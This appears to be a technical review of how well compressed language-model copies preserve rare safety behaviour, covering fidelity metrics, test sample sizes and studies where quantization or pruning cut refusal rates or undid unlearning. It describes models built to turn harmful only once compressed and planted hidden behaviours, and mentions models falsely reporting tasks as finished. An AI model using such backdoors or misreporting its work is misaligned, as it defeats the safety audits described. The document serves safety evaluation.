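A cryptographic hash can't measure how close a lossy copy is to its original, so developers report fidelity scores averaged over ordinary text. These scores can look excellent even if a rare behaviour has become ten times as common in the copy or has disappeared.

### Five scores on one example

Suppose someone asks a model for help with a weapon, and only four tokens can start the response. "I" and "Sorry" start refusals, "This" starts a warning, and "Sure" starts a dangerous answer.

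| First token | Original, p | Copy, q | Smaller of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I" | 0.4600 | 0.4400 | 0.4400 |
| "Sorry" | 0.4400 | 0.4600 | 0.4400 |
| "This" | 0.0999 | 0.0990 | 0.0990 |
| "Sure" | 0.0001 | 0.0010 | 0.0001 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences, ½ × Σ |p_i − q_i|, or 0.0209 here. The expected acceptance rate is the sum of the last column, Σ min(p_i, q_i). It always equals one minus the total variation, so here it is 0.9791. This is also the highest possible probability that one token drawn from each model will match, if the random draws can be coordinated.

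KL divergence is Σ p_i × log(p_i/q_i), or 0.0016 nats in this example. It weights each token by the original's probability.

The original's most likely token is "I" and the copy's is "Sorry", so this position counts as a flip. The flip is harmless because both words begin a refusal. The dangerous opening has become ten times as likely, but that change accounts for only 0.0009 of the total variation. For a longer text, the software feeds both models the same words, averages total variation and KL divergence over all positions, and reports the share of positions that flipped.

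Perplexity is calculated from a single model, using the average log-probability it assigns to the tokens of a text. If the original gives two successive tokens a probability of 0.4 each and the copy gives them 0.2 and 0.8, both models have a perplexity of 2.5. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that quantized models' log-probabilities looked like the original's with symmetric noise added. Such noise cancels in the average, so perplexity can stay the same however large the noise is.

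### Changed answers that cancel out

Benchmark accuracy has the same weakness. Dutta and colleagues tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the 16-bit models', but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Counting changes from one wrong answer to another would raise these figures by 20% to 40%. The gains and losses roughly balance because models are usually less sure of their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes those more often. In a 4-bit Llama-2-70B, 5.0% of the right answers on MMLU changed, compared with 13.2% of the wrong ones, some of which became right.

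*Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes how many results change from whether they improve or worsen. On a benchmark of N prompts, the score changes by (gains − losses)/N. With 40 gains and 40 losses on 1,000 prompts, the score stays the same although 80 results have changed.

They then examined which of these KL divergence reflects, using 28 quantized copies of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B. Across all the copies of a model, higher KL went with lower benchmark scores, with rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86. But badly damaged copies produced most of that pattern. Among the copies closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither distinguishable from zero. KL still tracked how many results had changed in these copies, but not whether the changes were gains or losses. The benchmarks covered skills such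 as coding and mathematics, not safety, but an auditor has the same problem because new refusals and new dangerous answers can both raise KL.

### Converting a score into flips

Most reports on compression give KL divergence, which is hard to translate into a number of changed tokens. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, measured the relationship between the two on 802 altered copies of 19 open models, using five text collections. The alterations included quantization, pruning, removing layers and adding random noise, but not hashing or sketching.

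The share of positions where a copy's top token differed from the original model's, divided by the average total variation, had a median of 1.05 and fell between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies. So if a report gives an average total variation of 0.02, the copy's top token differs at about 2% of positions.

KL divergence has no such fixed conversion. When a small disturbance doubles, total variation and flips roughly double but KL quadruples, so flips follow the square root of KL. The ratio of flips to the square root of average KL varied about fourfold across models and texts, mainly because the same average KL can be spread across tokens in different ways. If 100 tokens each have a KL of 0.01, the average square root is 0.1. If one token has a KL of 1 and the other 99 have zero, the average KL is still 0.01, but the average square root is only 0.01 and there will be far fewer flips.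 Mathematics problems are closer to the second pattern, because the model is nearly certain of most of their tokens.

Felicio also compared pairs of copies from different models and texts whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. The copy with more flips had the better KL score in 11% of the pairs and the better total variation score in 1%. In a test with predictions registered in advance, the ratio of flips to total variation stayed between 0.98 and 1.05 for eight models on computer code. The ratio was less reliable in a later test on three new models, and for one of them the median on code fell to 0.91.

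The ratio is close to one because compression tends to disturb token scores much as random noise would, but this isn't guaranteed. Felicio does prove a guarantee for single positions. If the original model's top token leads the next by a probability of δ, another token can overtake it only if the total variation at that position is at least δ/2. For example, a refusal token with a probability of 0.90 and a runner-up at 0.05 can't lose its lead until the total variation there reaches 0.425. To use this bound, an auditor needs the total variation at that position, which an average over a whole text doesn't provide.

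Even an accurate flip count doesn't measure how much the flips matter. Felicio compared two pruned copies of Gemma-3-4B that had the same KL on a set of mathematics problems and nearly the same flip rate. One lost 33.3 percentage points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. All these measurements also evaluate the copy on the original's text, so they don't show how changes compound when the copy generates its own text.

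### Two meanings of lossless

In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) looked for the fewest bits per weight that meet each of two standards. A "task-lossless" copy keeps at least 99% of the original's average benchmark score. A "distribution-lossless" copy has an expected acceptance rate of about 0.99, relaxed to 0.985 for some models. Their method gives each layer its own precision, from 2 to 8 bits, based on how much rounding that layer's weights changes the model's outputs on sample text.

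| Model | Bits to hold benchmark scores | Bits for about 99% expected agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.72 | 5.70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.59 | 4.98 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.30 | 5.19 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.59 | 6.55 |

The figures for Qwen3.5-27B leave out some layers that stayed at 16 bits, so the whole file averages more than 3.30.

Copies that meet only the benchmark standard can differ from the original in ways that are easy to measure. On 1,319 mathematics problems, the 4.72-bit copy of Qwen3-8B was about as accurate as the original but wrote 2.2% more tokens of reasoning. The 5.70-bit copy wrote no more than the original.

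Fidelity depends on the range the rounding grid covers as well as on the number of bits. If a layer's weights run from −0.8 to 1.2, a grid centred on zero has to run from −1.2 to 1.2. Its steps are then 1.2 times as wide as they need to be, and the average squared rounding error is 1.44 times as large. On Llama-3.1-8B, centred grids needed 7.0 bits to reach 99% expected agreement, while grids fitted to the weights needed 5.5.

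For an audit, the main weakness of this agreement score is that Helcig and colleagues compute it from only the original model's ten most likely tokens at each position. They argue that the other tokens have negligible probability, which is reasonable when measuring average agreement. But a token that begins a dangerous response with a probability of one in 100,000 will usually rank below tenth, so the score will usually omit it.

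Comparing only the most likely tokens saves storage. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, and Nikolić and colleagues calculate that storing all their probabilities takes about 485 KB per position, compared with 480 bytes for the top 60. They also point out that software often samples from only a few top tokens, so the rest never appear. That justifies leaving out the rest if every user has those settings, but not if customers can change them or run the weights themselves. Rescaling the top tokens' probabilities to add up to one also hides any probability that the copy has moved to other tokens. Nikolić and colleagues add a penalty when a token from the original's top group drops out of the copy's.

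Helcig and colleagues also checked which tokens changed in the 5.70-bit copy. The top choice differed at 124 of 6,531 token positions across 15 prompts, and they judged all the differences to be minor and stylistic. The prompts asked for things like a cookie recipe and an explanation of photosynthesis, and none tried to elicit anything dangerous.

### What a good average allows

Total variation limits how much rare behaviour can differ between two models. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, prove that grouping outputs together cannot increase total variation. So if an auditor sorts all possible responses into dangerous and harmless ones, the share of dangerous responses can't differ between the two models by more than the total variation between their whole responses.

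For rare behaviour this limit is very loose, because it applies to the absolute difference between the two models' rates. If the whole-response total variation is 0.01 and the original model gives a dangerous response 0.01% of the time, the copy's rate could be anywhere from 0% to 1.01%. Qamar and colleagues say that their scores do not directly establish safety.

Published scores are also per token, and small differences add up over a response. If total variation is 0.01 at every token, two models may produce the same 100-token response only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of the time, even when their random draws match as well as possible. Up to 63% of responses could therefore differ, though perhaps by only a word. To guarantee that a behaviour seen in one in 10,000 responses keeps at least half its rate, total variation over the whole response would have to be at most 0.00005. Over 100 tokens, that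 is 0.0000005 per token, 20,000 times smaller than the 0.01 of a distribution-lossless copy.

KL divergence allows even larger relative changes. With responses sorted into two groups, and dangerous rates of a in the original and b in the copy, the whole-response KL is at least

a × log(a/b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

If the original's rate a is one in 1,000 and the copy's rate b is 1.7 in 100 million, the KL is 0.01 nats. A whole-response KL of 0.01 is therefore compatible with the behaviour becoming about 60,000 times rarer, but it allows a rise only to about 1.35%, or 13.5 times the original rate. The formula weights outcomes by the original's probability, so a copy can lose a rare behaviour while adding little to the KL. This is a problem for a stand-in, because missing a danger is worse than raising a false alarm.

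Real copies have a larger KL than this example. The 5.70-bit Qwen3-8B has a KL of 0.0023 nats per token. KL adds up across tokens, so at that rate a 100-token response would have a KL of about 0.23 nats.

Averaging over prompts can hide a change in rare behaviour. If a copy matched its original on 9,999 of 10,000 prompts and had nothing in common with it on the last, its expected acceptance rate would still be 99.99%.

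These are the worst cases the scores allow, not predictions. Compression isn't targeted at particular behaviours, and if it acts much like random noise, as Felicio found for top tokens, most rare behaviours will probably change far less. But the same score is compatible with either a slight change or a near-total loss, so an auditor has to test the behaviour itself to find out which has happened.

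### Counting dangerous responses

The simplest direct test samples N responses and counts the dangerous ones. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing none is (1 − r)^N. Setting this to 5% gives r ≈ 3/N, so an auditor who sees no dangerous responses among N can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/N. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 responses, none of them dangerous. The approximation is slightly too high for very small samples. Helcig and colleagues' check used 15 prompts, and seeing no dangerous responses to that many would only show, at the same confidence, that the rate is below 18%.

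This bound applies to the model that produced the responses, on prompts like those in the test. To carry a result from the copy over to the original, the auditor has to compare their rates. The usual formula for the number of responses needed from each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Distinguishing a rate of one in 10,000 from half that rate requires an n of about 470,000.

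A test this large can cancel the saving that justified using a copy. By the end, the auditor has run the original 470,000 times and seen about 47 dangerous responses, which is enough to estimate how often the original produces them to within about 30% without the copy. The comparison is worthwhile only if the auditor then uses the copy for many more runs, and only for behaviours that the comparison covered.

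Failing to find a difference is not evidence that the rates are equal, since a small test would miss almost any difference. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The auditor decides in advance which ratios of the two rates are tolerable, and accepts the copy only if the data rule out all the others. If the rates are in fact equal and the tolerated ratio runs from 1/k to k, each model has to produce roughly

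n = 2 × (1 − p)/p × (2.93/log k)²

responses for an 80% chance of passing, where p is the shared rate. The table gives the results at a 5% error rate.

| Rate of the behaviour | Copy within a factor of 2 | Copy within a factor of 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 320 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 100 | 3,500 | 51,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 356,000 | 5.2 million |

The factor-of-two column corresponds to about 36 dangerous responses from each model when the behaviour is rare. If only a fall in the rate matters, about 26 are enough.

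### Giving both models the same prompts

The calculations above treat the two sets of responses as unrelated. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) get more information from each response by giving both models the same prompts and comparing the results prompt by prompt. They use a version of McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts where the results differ. If compression has made no difference to the overall rate, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. Suppose the original gives a dangerous response on six prompts where the copy doesn't, and the reverse never happens. The chance of a split that lopsided, in either direction, is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%.

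Testing both models on the same prompts helps much more when particular prompts reliably trigger the behaviour. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 always triggers it in the original, and the copy responds safely to half of those prompts but is otherwise unchanged. Testing about 158,000 prompts then gives an 80% chance of seeing at least six disagreements, which is a third of the number of prompts needed without pairing. If every prompt instead carries the same tiny chance of a dangerous response, pairing helps very little, because the two models will nearly always fail on different prompts by chance.

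Using the same random numbers for both models can help in that case. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) uses a sampler that adds a random number to each token's log-probability and picks the token with the highest total. When two models share these random numbers and have similar probabilities, they usually pick the same token. This reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75% for sufficiently similar models, in tests that included 4-bit and 8-bit copies of Llama-3.1-8B. A 75% reduction would cut 470,000 responses to about 118,000. However, the tests used ordinary benchmarks, and the benefit may be smaller for rare behaviour in long responses, where the two texts have more chances to diverge.

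Pairing also lets an auditor separate the effects of compression from ordinary variation. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same 16-bit model twice with identical settings, 1.3% of the scores changed. Moving it to a different type of GPU changed 2.7%. An auditor should therefore run the original twice and compare the differences between those runs with the differences between the original and the copy.

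One of their recommendations, removing prompts that are unlikely to flip, is riskier for safety tests. They suggest it because prompts on which both models agree add computation but no information. They ran the original ten times with a little randomness and dropped the prompts it always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved a test of 12,032 questions and kept 2,116 of the 2,472 flips that a 4-bit copy produced. The other 14% of flips were on the dropped questions. In a safety test, this method would drop a prompt that the original always refuses but the copy answers.

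All of these methods still run the original on every prompt. Importance sampling, which a later section explains, can reduce the number of runs.

### What an acceptance test would contain

To test whether a copy can stand in for its original, auditors have to name the behaviours the test covers. "Safety" is too broad to measure, but they can count how often a model gives working instructions for making a nerve agent or reports a task as finished when it isn't. A copy can preserve one of these behaviours and lose the other, so each needs its own result.

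Before seeing any data, the auditor should also decide how much change to tolerate in the rate of each behaviour. If the compressed model is only a stand-in for the original, the lower limit matters more. An auditor might accept a copy that gives dangerous instructions three times as often as the original, but reject one that gives them less than half as often. If the compressed model is the product, its own rate matters more than the ratio to the original's rate, and the limit should be a maximum rate.

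The inputs should make the behaviour common enough to measure. As the table above shows, measuring a behaviour that appears in one response out of 10 takes about a thousandth as many responses as measuring one that appears in one out of 10,000. Known jailbreaks, long conversations and requests in less common languages may raise the rate. The test set should exclude any text that the developer used for compression or repair, because the copy is likely to match the original most closely on that text.

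How the auditor finds these inputs can bias the result. A search that uses only the copy will never find the behaviours the copy has lost, so at least part of the search has to use the original. The auditor then has to collect fresh responses from both models. Suppose each model has a 10% chance of responding dangerously to each of 1,000 prompts, and the auditor runs the original once and keeps the roughly 100 prompts on which it fails. The original failed on all 100 in that first run, but in a fresh run each model will fail on about 10.

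Passing such a test supports using the copy for the named behaviours on inputs similar to those tested, but the test doesn't cover a trigger that nobody has thought of.

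## How compression has changed safety behaviour in tests

Two searches of the preprint server arXiv on 6 December 2026 found no safety evaluation of a hashed or sketched model. The experiments below used quantization, pruning, distillation or low-rank compression, mostly on models with fewer than 10 billion weights. They measure how refusals and other safety behaviour change when compression alters a model's weights, but any conclusion about hashing must be inferred.

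### Refusals lost while quality held

In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Sahil Kadadekar tested 51 combinations of model and format, made up of six baselines and 45 quantized copies. The copies come from six models with between 1 billion and about 7 billion weights. Most of the quantized copies are in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, at roughly 2 to 8 bits per weight. The other 11 were made with AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample text to decide how to round.

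Kadadekar calls a copy a hidden danger if its quality score falls by no more than 2 percentage points while its refusal rate on harmful requests falls by at least 10. Nine copies met this definition, and their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points. A tenth missed it because its quality score fell by 2.1 points.

| Format | Copies | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusal, by AI judge (points) |
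| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GGUF, 8-bit | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| GGUF, 6-bit | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| GGUF, 5-bit | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 4-bit | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| GGUF, 3-bit | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| GGUF, 2-bit | 6 | 1 | 16.4 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

None of the 16 copies at 5 bits or more was a hidden danger, and their refusal rates barely changed. None of the 4-bit GGUF copies was a hidden danger either, although one failed Kadadekar's full set of checks. But seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ copies, which use almost the same number of bits as the 4-bit GGUF copies, were hidden dangers, so bit count alone is a poor guide to the risk.

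There are reasons to doubt the most extreme results. For the GPTQ copy of a 1-billion-weight Llama model, the refusal rate fell by 68 points while the quality score rose by 8.5. Rounding a finished model's weights seldom improves it that much, so something else, such as the software or the prompt format, may have differed between the copy and the baseline. In the 3-bit case, the refusal rate fell by 13.6 points on the main measure, but no 3-bit copy changed by more than 8.2 points when scored by the AI judge.

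A second AI judge relabelled 11,470 responses and agreed with the first on 89.9% of them. All ten cases remained under the second judge's labels. No human checked the labels. The tests used single prompts in English, and nobody has repeated them on much larger models.

Kadadekar also looked for a quality measure that could stand in for a safety test. In all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. A developer therefore cannot use the relationship found in one model to infer another model's safety from its quality score.

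### The same number of bits, opposite changes

Refusal might change because of the size of the rounding error or because of its pattern. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, separated these two possible causes in three chat models with 3 to 4 billion weights each. One test measured how often a model continued a harmful reply already started for it. The other used jailbreak prompts and let the model begin its own reply.

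On the first test, 4-bit quantization raised the rate of harmful replies from Qwen2.5-3B from 18.0% to 24.2%. On the second, it lowered the share of jailbreak prompts that Llama-3.2-3B complied with from 45.0% to 34.8%. Llama also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests worded like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognizing harm. The third model showed no significant change on either test.

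Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with errors of the same size in a different pattern, either shuffling the real ones or drawing random numbers. Over six draws, the average change was +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama, neither distinguishable from zero. Reversing the sign of every real rounding error moved each model in the opposite direction, and doubling the errors moved it further in the original direction. The specific pattern of rounding errors therefore caused most of the change.

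Random errors can be harmful even when their average effect is near zero, because anyone who compresses a model gets only one draw. In Llama, the changes across the six draws ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points.

Some of these changes in safety behaviour would not have shown up in perplexity. When Kaya added only half of the real rounding error to Llama, the model's average log-probability on harmless replies worsened by 0.005 nats per token, equivalent to a 0.5% rise in perplexity, but its compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points. In Qwen, the 4-bit format that worsened log-probabilities most barely changed the rate of harmful replies.

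After correction for the number of tests, no 8-bit copy changed a rate significantly, although the labels on individual replies changed for 3% to 10% of prompts. The 4-bit GGUF format that did well in Kadadekar's comparison also caused no significant change in Llama or Qwen here. The size of the changes is less certain. Qwen's rise was 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4) according to the labels from Kaya, the only human annotator, but 6.2 points according to the AI judge.

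These results help explain why published audits of 4-bit models disagree. Two auditors can correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same model if they test different 4-bit files of it.

Neither of two checks on a copy's internals could replace a behavioural test. In many chat models, one direction in the activations largely controls refusal, and comparing that direction between two models takes little compute. In Kadadekar's copies, it stayed almost the same (a cosine similarity above 0.97, where 1 means identical) even when refusal had collapsed. Kaya measured how far each copy's activations had moved along the direction, and several copies moved nearly as far as the 4-bit Qwen without becoming more compliant.

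### How well quantization usually does

Many quantized models show little change in safety behaviour. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or improved a model's trustworthiness. *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compares quantization with pruning and with distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the original. Its safety score combines resistance to jailbreaks, refusal of harmful requests and willingness to answer harmless ones, scaled so that the original model scores 100.

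| Compression | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8-bit quantization (SmoothQuant) | 101.9 | 96.3 |
| 4-bit quantization (AWQ) | 98.0 | 93.1 |
| 4-bit quantization (GPTQ) | 84.4 | 86.8 |
| Half the weights pruned (Wanda) | 100.7 | 76.7 |
| Half the weights pruned (SparseGPT) | 100.9 | 78.3 |
| Distillation to about half size | 84.2–86.4 | 71.9 |

GPTQ did worse than AWQ on both models. Pruning left Llama's safety score intact but cut Qwen's by more than a fifth. The pruned Llama models were badly damaged in other ways, and the one pruned with Wanda kept only 40% of the original model's score on reasoning problems.

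Across 17 pairs of method and model, the rank correlation between retained performance and retained safety was −0.04. Truthfulness, robustness and ethics scores followed performance, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.90. With so few pairs, the true correlation for safety could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.45, but even a moderate link would be far too weak to let a developer skip the safety tests. The safety score is also an average of three ratios, so a compressed copy could resist fewer jailbreaks, answer more harmless questions and still score near 100.

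Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Q-resafe*, found much larger safety losses. They tried four quantization methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B-Instruct, and every one made both models comply with more harmful requests. Three of the methods fine-tune the model during quantization. When the fine-tuning data were ten harmless conversations, the 4-bit copies of Llama-2 complied with 17% to 42% of harmful requests, up from 0.3% before quantization.

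The 8-bit copies did almost as badly, at 15% to 42%. Since 8-bit rounding is far more precise than 4-bit, the fine-tuning probably caused most of the decline in safety. Fine-tuning can't explain the results for AWQ, which doesn't use it. Under more random sampling settings, Llama-2's compliance rose from 29.8% before quantization to 42.4% after AWQ at 4 bits and 39.1% at 8 bits. This is hard to reconcile with Kaya's 8-bit results. The models, prompts and sampling all differed, and no published test separates their effects.

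### Failed attempts and real refusals

A compressed model can give fewer dangerous answers because it has become worse at answering anything. In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested a 13-billion-weight model that answers questions about images. They used an AI judge to sort the model's responses to harmful requests into three groups.

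| Version | Genuine refusal | Incoherent | Harmful compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| Half the weights pruned | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |
| 4-bit quantization | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% |

The pruned model lost nearly half of its refusals, yet it would score as the safest of the three on a test that counted only harmful compliance. The 4-bit model stayed closer to the original.

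Elluru and colleagues also asked whether refusal depends on a few critical components that could be left uncompressed. They identified 30 components whose activations strongly affected refusal and pruned half the weights in only those components. The model then refused 32.5% of harmful requests, compared with 32.6% when they pruned 30 components chosen at random. Protecting a small set of such components would therefore probably not have preserved this model's refusals.

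Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, have the same problem. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, compressed three of them and had an AI judge rate the harmfulness of their answers to two sets of 50 jailbreak prompts. Quantization kept both safety and reasoning closest to those of the original models, followed by pruning.

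The largest apparent safety gains came from compressing the model's stored activations for earlier text, which leaves the weights unchanged. In an 8-billion-weight model, the average harm rating on one set of fifty prompts fell from 2.92 to below 0.8 on a six-point scale, while the model's score on a mathematics competition fell from 47% to 20%. The model still tried to answer the harmful requests but failed more often, and it did not refuse more often. Fifty prompts are too few to rank methods that differ slightly, but a change this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

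When a company serves the compressed model, a failed attempt reduces the immediate harm. Failed attempts are a much bigger problem when an auditor tests a compressed copy in place of the original, because the original may succeed where the copy failed. The auditor should count refusals, failed attempts and harmful answers separately, and treat a rise in failed attempts as a reason to go back to the original.

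### Rare and atypical inputs

The concern that compression does the most harm to unusual cases began with image classifiers. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) trained 30 networks at each level of pruning on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They tested whether pruning changed accuracy in each category by more or less than it did overall. They also listed the images for which the most common answer among the compressed networks differed from that among the uncompressed ones.

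| Compression | Accuracy | Categories with a significant change | Images with a different usual answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 76.68% | | |
| 30% pruned | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% pruned | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% pruned | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% pruned | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, whole numbers only | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

Pruning 70% of the weights lowered overall accuracy by less than 2 points but shifted accuracy in more than a third of the categories. On average, the categories that got worse lost more than the others gained. The 8-bit networks showed much less of this uneven damage.

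The 16-bit row helps show how much of this is noise, because storing weights in 16 bits should hardly affect an image classifier. At a 5% significance level, about 50 of 1,000 categories would show a significant effect by chance, so the row's 58 categories and 2,019 images probably reflect ordinary variation between training runs. Compared with that baseline, pruning 30% of the weights did no detectable uneven harm, but pruning 90% clearly did.

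The affected images were also hard for uncompressed networks, which classified only 39.8% of a sample of them correctly, compared with 76.8% of the whole test set. Hooker and colleagues also asked 85 people to look at 1,230 images. About 44% of the affected images required telling apart very similar categories, compared with 9% of the others, and 20% had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9% of the others. So "atypical" here covers bad labels as well as unusual subjects. Each pruned network was trained from new random weights, so the study compares groups of networks and does not measure how closely a compressed copy matches a particular original.

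In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) later found a similar concentration in language models with 7 billion to 70 billion weights. They tested 3-bit and 4-bit methods and found much larger errors on some passages of web text than on others. These were largely the same passages whichever method was used, and across 50 pairs of methods the errors had an average correlation of 0.82. A second quantized copy is therefore a poor check on the first, because both are likely to be least reliable on the same inputs. An auditor who knows which inputs are most affected still cannot tell from this which way the answers will move, and Kaya's 4-bit copies moved in different directions.

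#### Stereotyped answers after pruning

In *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) pruned three models with Wanda, which removes weights that are small or whose inputs are usually small. They used test questions that do not contain enough information to answer. A typical question describes two people and asks which of them did something. The right answer is "unknown", and the stereotype score is the share of responses that pick the person a stereotype would suggest.

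| Model | Perplexity, half pruned | Stereotype score, original | Half pruned | 70% pruned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | +3.5% | 0.282 | 0.519 | 0.405 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +46.5% | 0.065 | 0.065 | 0.332 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | +27.6% | 0.149 | 0.144 | 0.381 |

Removing half of Mistral's weights hardly changed its perplexity but raised its stereotype score by 83.7%, to well above the 0.333 expected from guessing among three answers. At the same level of compression, perplexity rose much more in the other two models, but they became no more biased. Mistral therefore clearly shows that perplexity can miss an increase in bias, but one model in three is not enough to establish a general pattern. With 70% of the weights removed, all three models had higher stereotype scores than before compression.

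Rath and Maliakkal also followed the individual questions on which the original Mistral never gave the stereotyped answer in five tries. The copy with half its weights pruned gave that answer at least once on 41% of them. Chance differences between rounds of five tries explain very little of the 41%, because the figure was only 0.8% when they pruned a tenth of the weights.

In one study of quantization covering 50 models, up to 21% of responses switched between biased and unbiased. Overall bias scores changed by less than 2% because the switches in each direction nearly cancelled out. The original model's uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to switch as its confident ones. If refusals follow the same pattern, compression is most likely to change those where the original model was already close to complying.

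### Removed knowledge and planted behaviour

Developers sometimes train a finished model to forget dangerous knowledge, which is called unlearning. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* reports that quantizing such a model can undo the forgetting (cited in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, 2025).

Quantization can undo unlearning by rounding away the changes to the weights. Suppose a weight was 0.52, unlearning moved it to 0.54, and the 4-bit version of that layer can store only multiples of 0.1. Both values round to 0.5, so the quantized copy stores the same weight it would have stored without unlearning. Unlearning methods usually make small changes to preserve the model's other abilities, and rounding is most likely to erase small changes.

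If a company serves the 4-bit version, it has to test that version for the forgotten knowledge, even if the 16-bit version passed. If an auditor uses a 4-bit copy as a stand-in for the original, a dangerous answer from the copy would be wrong about how the original behaves. But it would show that the knowledge is still in the weights, where someone with access to them might recover it.

Chen and colleagues note in the *Q-resafe* paper that someone can deliberately build a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once compressed. Testing one version therefore cannot show that the other is safe.

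In the opposite case, an auditor looks in a compressed copy for a hidden behaviour that someone planted in the original. Compression changes a model's choice only when the error it introduces is larger than the gap between the options. Deliberate training can widen that gap, so a planted response may well survive mild quantization better than a dangerous answer that was only slightly more likely than the alternatives. Heavy pruning is riskier, especially with methods such as Wanda that remove weights the sample text seldom uses, because a rare trigger may depend on those weights. These are inferences from how the methods work. A clean result from a heavily compressed copy would be weak evidence that the original contains no such behaviour.

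### Invented steps and the structure of the error

So far the damage has depended on which weights an error affects and on the error's direction. Kennedy and Kennedy (2026), in *Fidelity Is Not Safety*, argue that patterns across a whole matrix matter too. They tested whether a model could follow a written procedure. Each prompt contained two procedures, and the model had to list the steps of one in order. They counted the steps in its answer that did not belong to that procedure, whether invented or taken from elsewhere.

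Researchers compared pruning with low-rank compression. Any matrix can be written as a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. Low-rank compression keeps the strongest patterns and drops the rest, which saves space because each pattern needs only one number per row and one per column.

Two statistics describe the resulting error, which is the original matrix minus the compressed one. The error rate is the sum of the squared errors divided by the sum of the squared original weights, the same measure as in the comparison of methods at 2 bits per weight. The coherent fraction is the share of the squared error that lies in the eight strongest patterns of the error itself:

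coherent fraction = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ₈²) / (sum of all squared errors),

where σ₁ to σ₈ are the eight largest singular values of the error. For a whole model, they add up the top and the bottom over all its matrices before dividing. A high value means that the errors in different weights line up, so that certain inputs pick up many of them at once.

| Model and compression | Perplexity, relative to original | Extra invented steps per answer | Coherent fraction | Error rate |
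| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B, mild low-rank | 1.07 | +1.73 | 0.80% | 1.59% |
| Mistral-7B, stronger low-rank | 1.20 | +2.93 | 0.79% | 3.10% |
| Mistral-7B, pruned | 1.18 | −0.15 | 0.54% | 3.19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mild low-rank | 1.09 | +0.06 | 0.90% | 0.65% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, stronger low-rank | 1.29 | +1.29 | 0.90% | 1.21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, pruned | 1.29 | +0.07 | 0.60% | 0.73% |

At about the same perplexity, the low-rank copies invented steps and the pruned copies did not. A third model, Qwen3-8B, showed a smaller difference in the same direction. Kennedy and Kennedy propose rejecting a copy if its coherent fraction is above 0.7% and its error rate is above 1%. This rule classifies all six copies correctly.

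The evidence that ordinary checks miss such copies is more limited. The paper treats a perplexity up to 1.15 times the original's as acceptable. The mild low-rank copies of Mistral and Llama both met that limit, but only Mistral's failed the test. The Qwen copy that failed was slightly over the limit, at 1.17.

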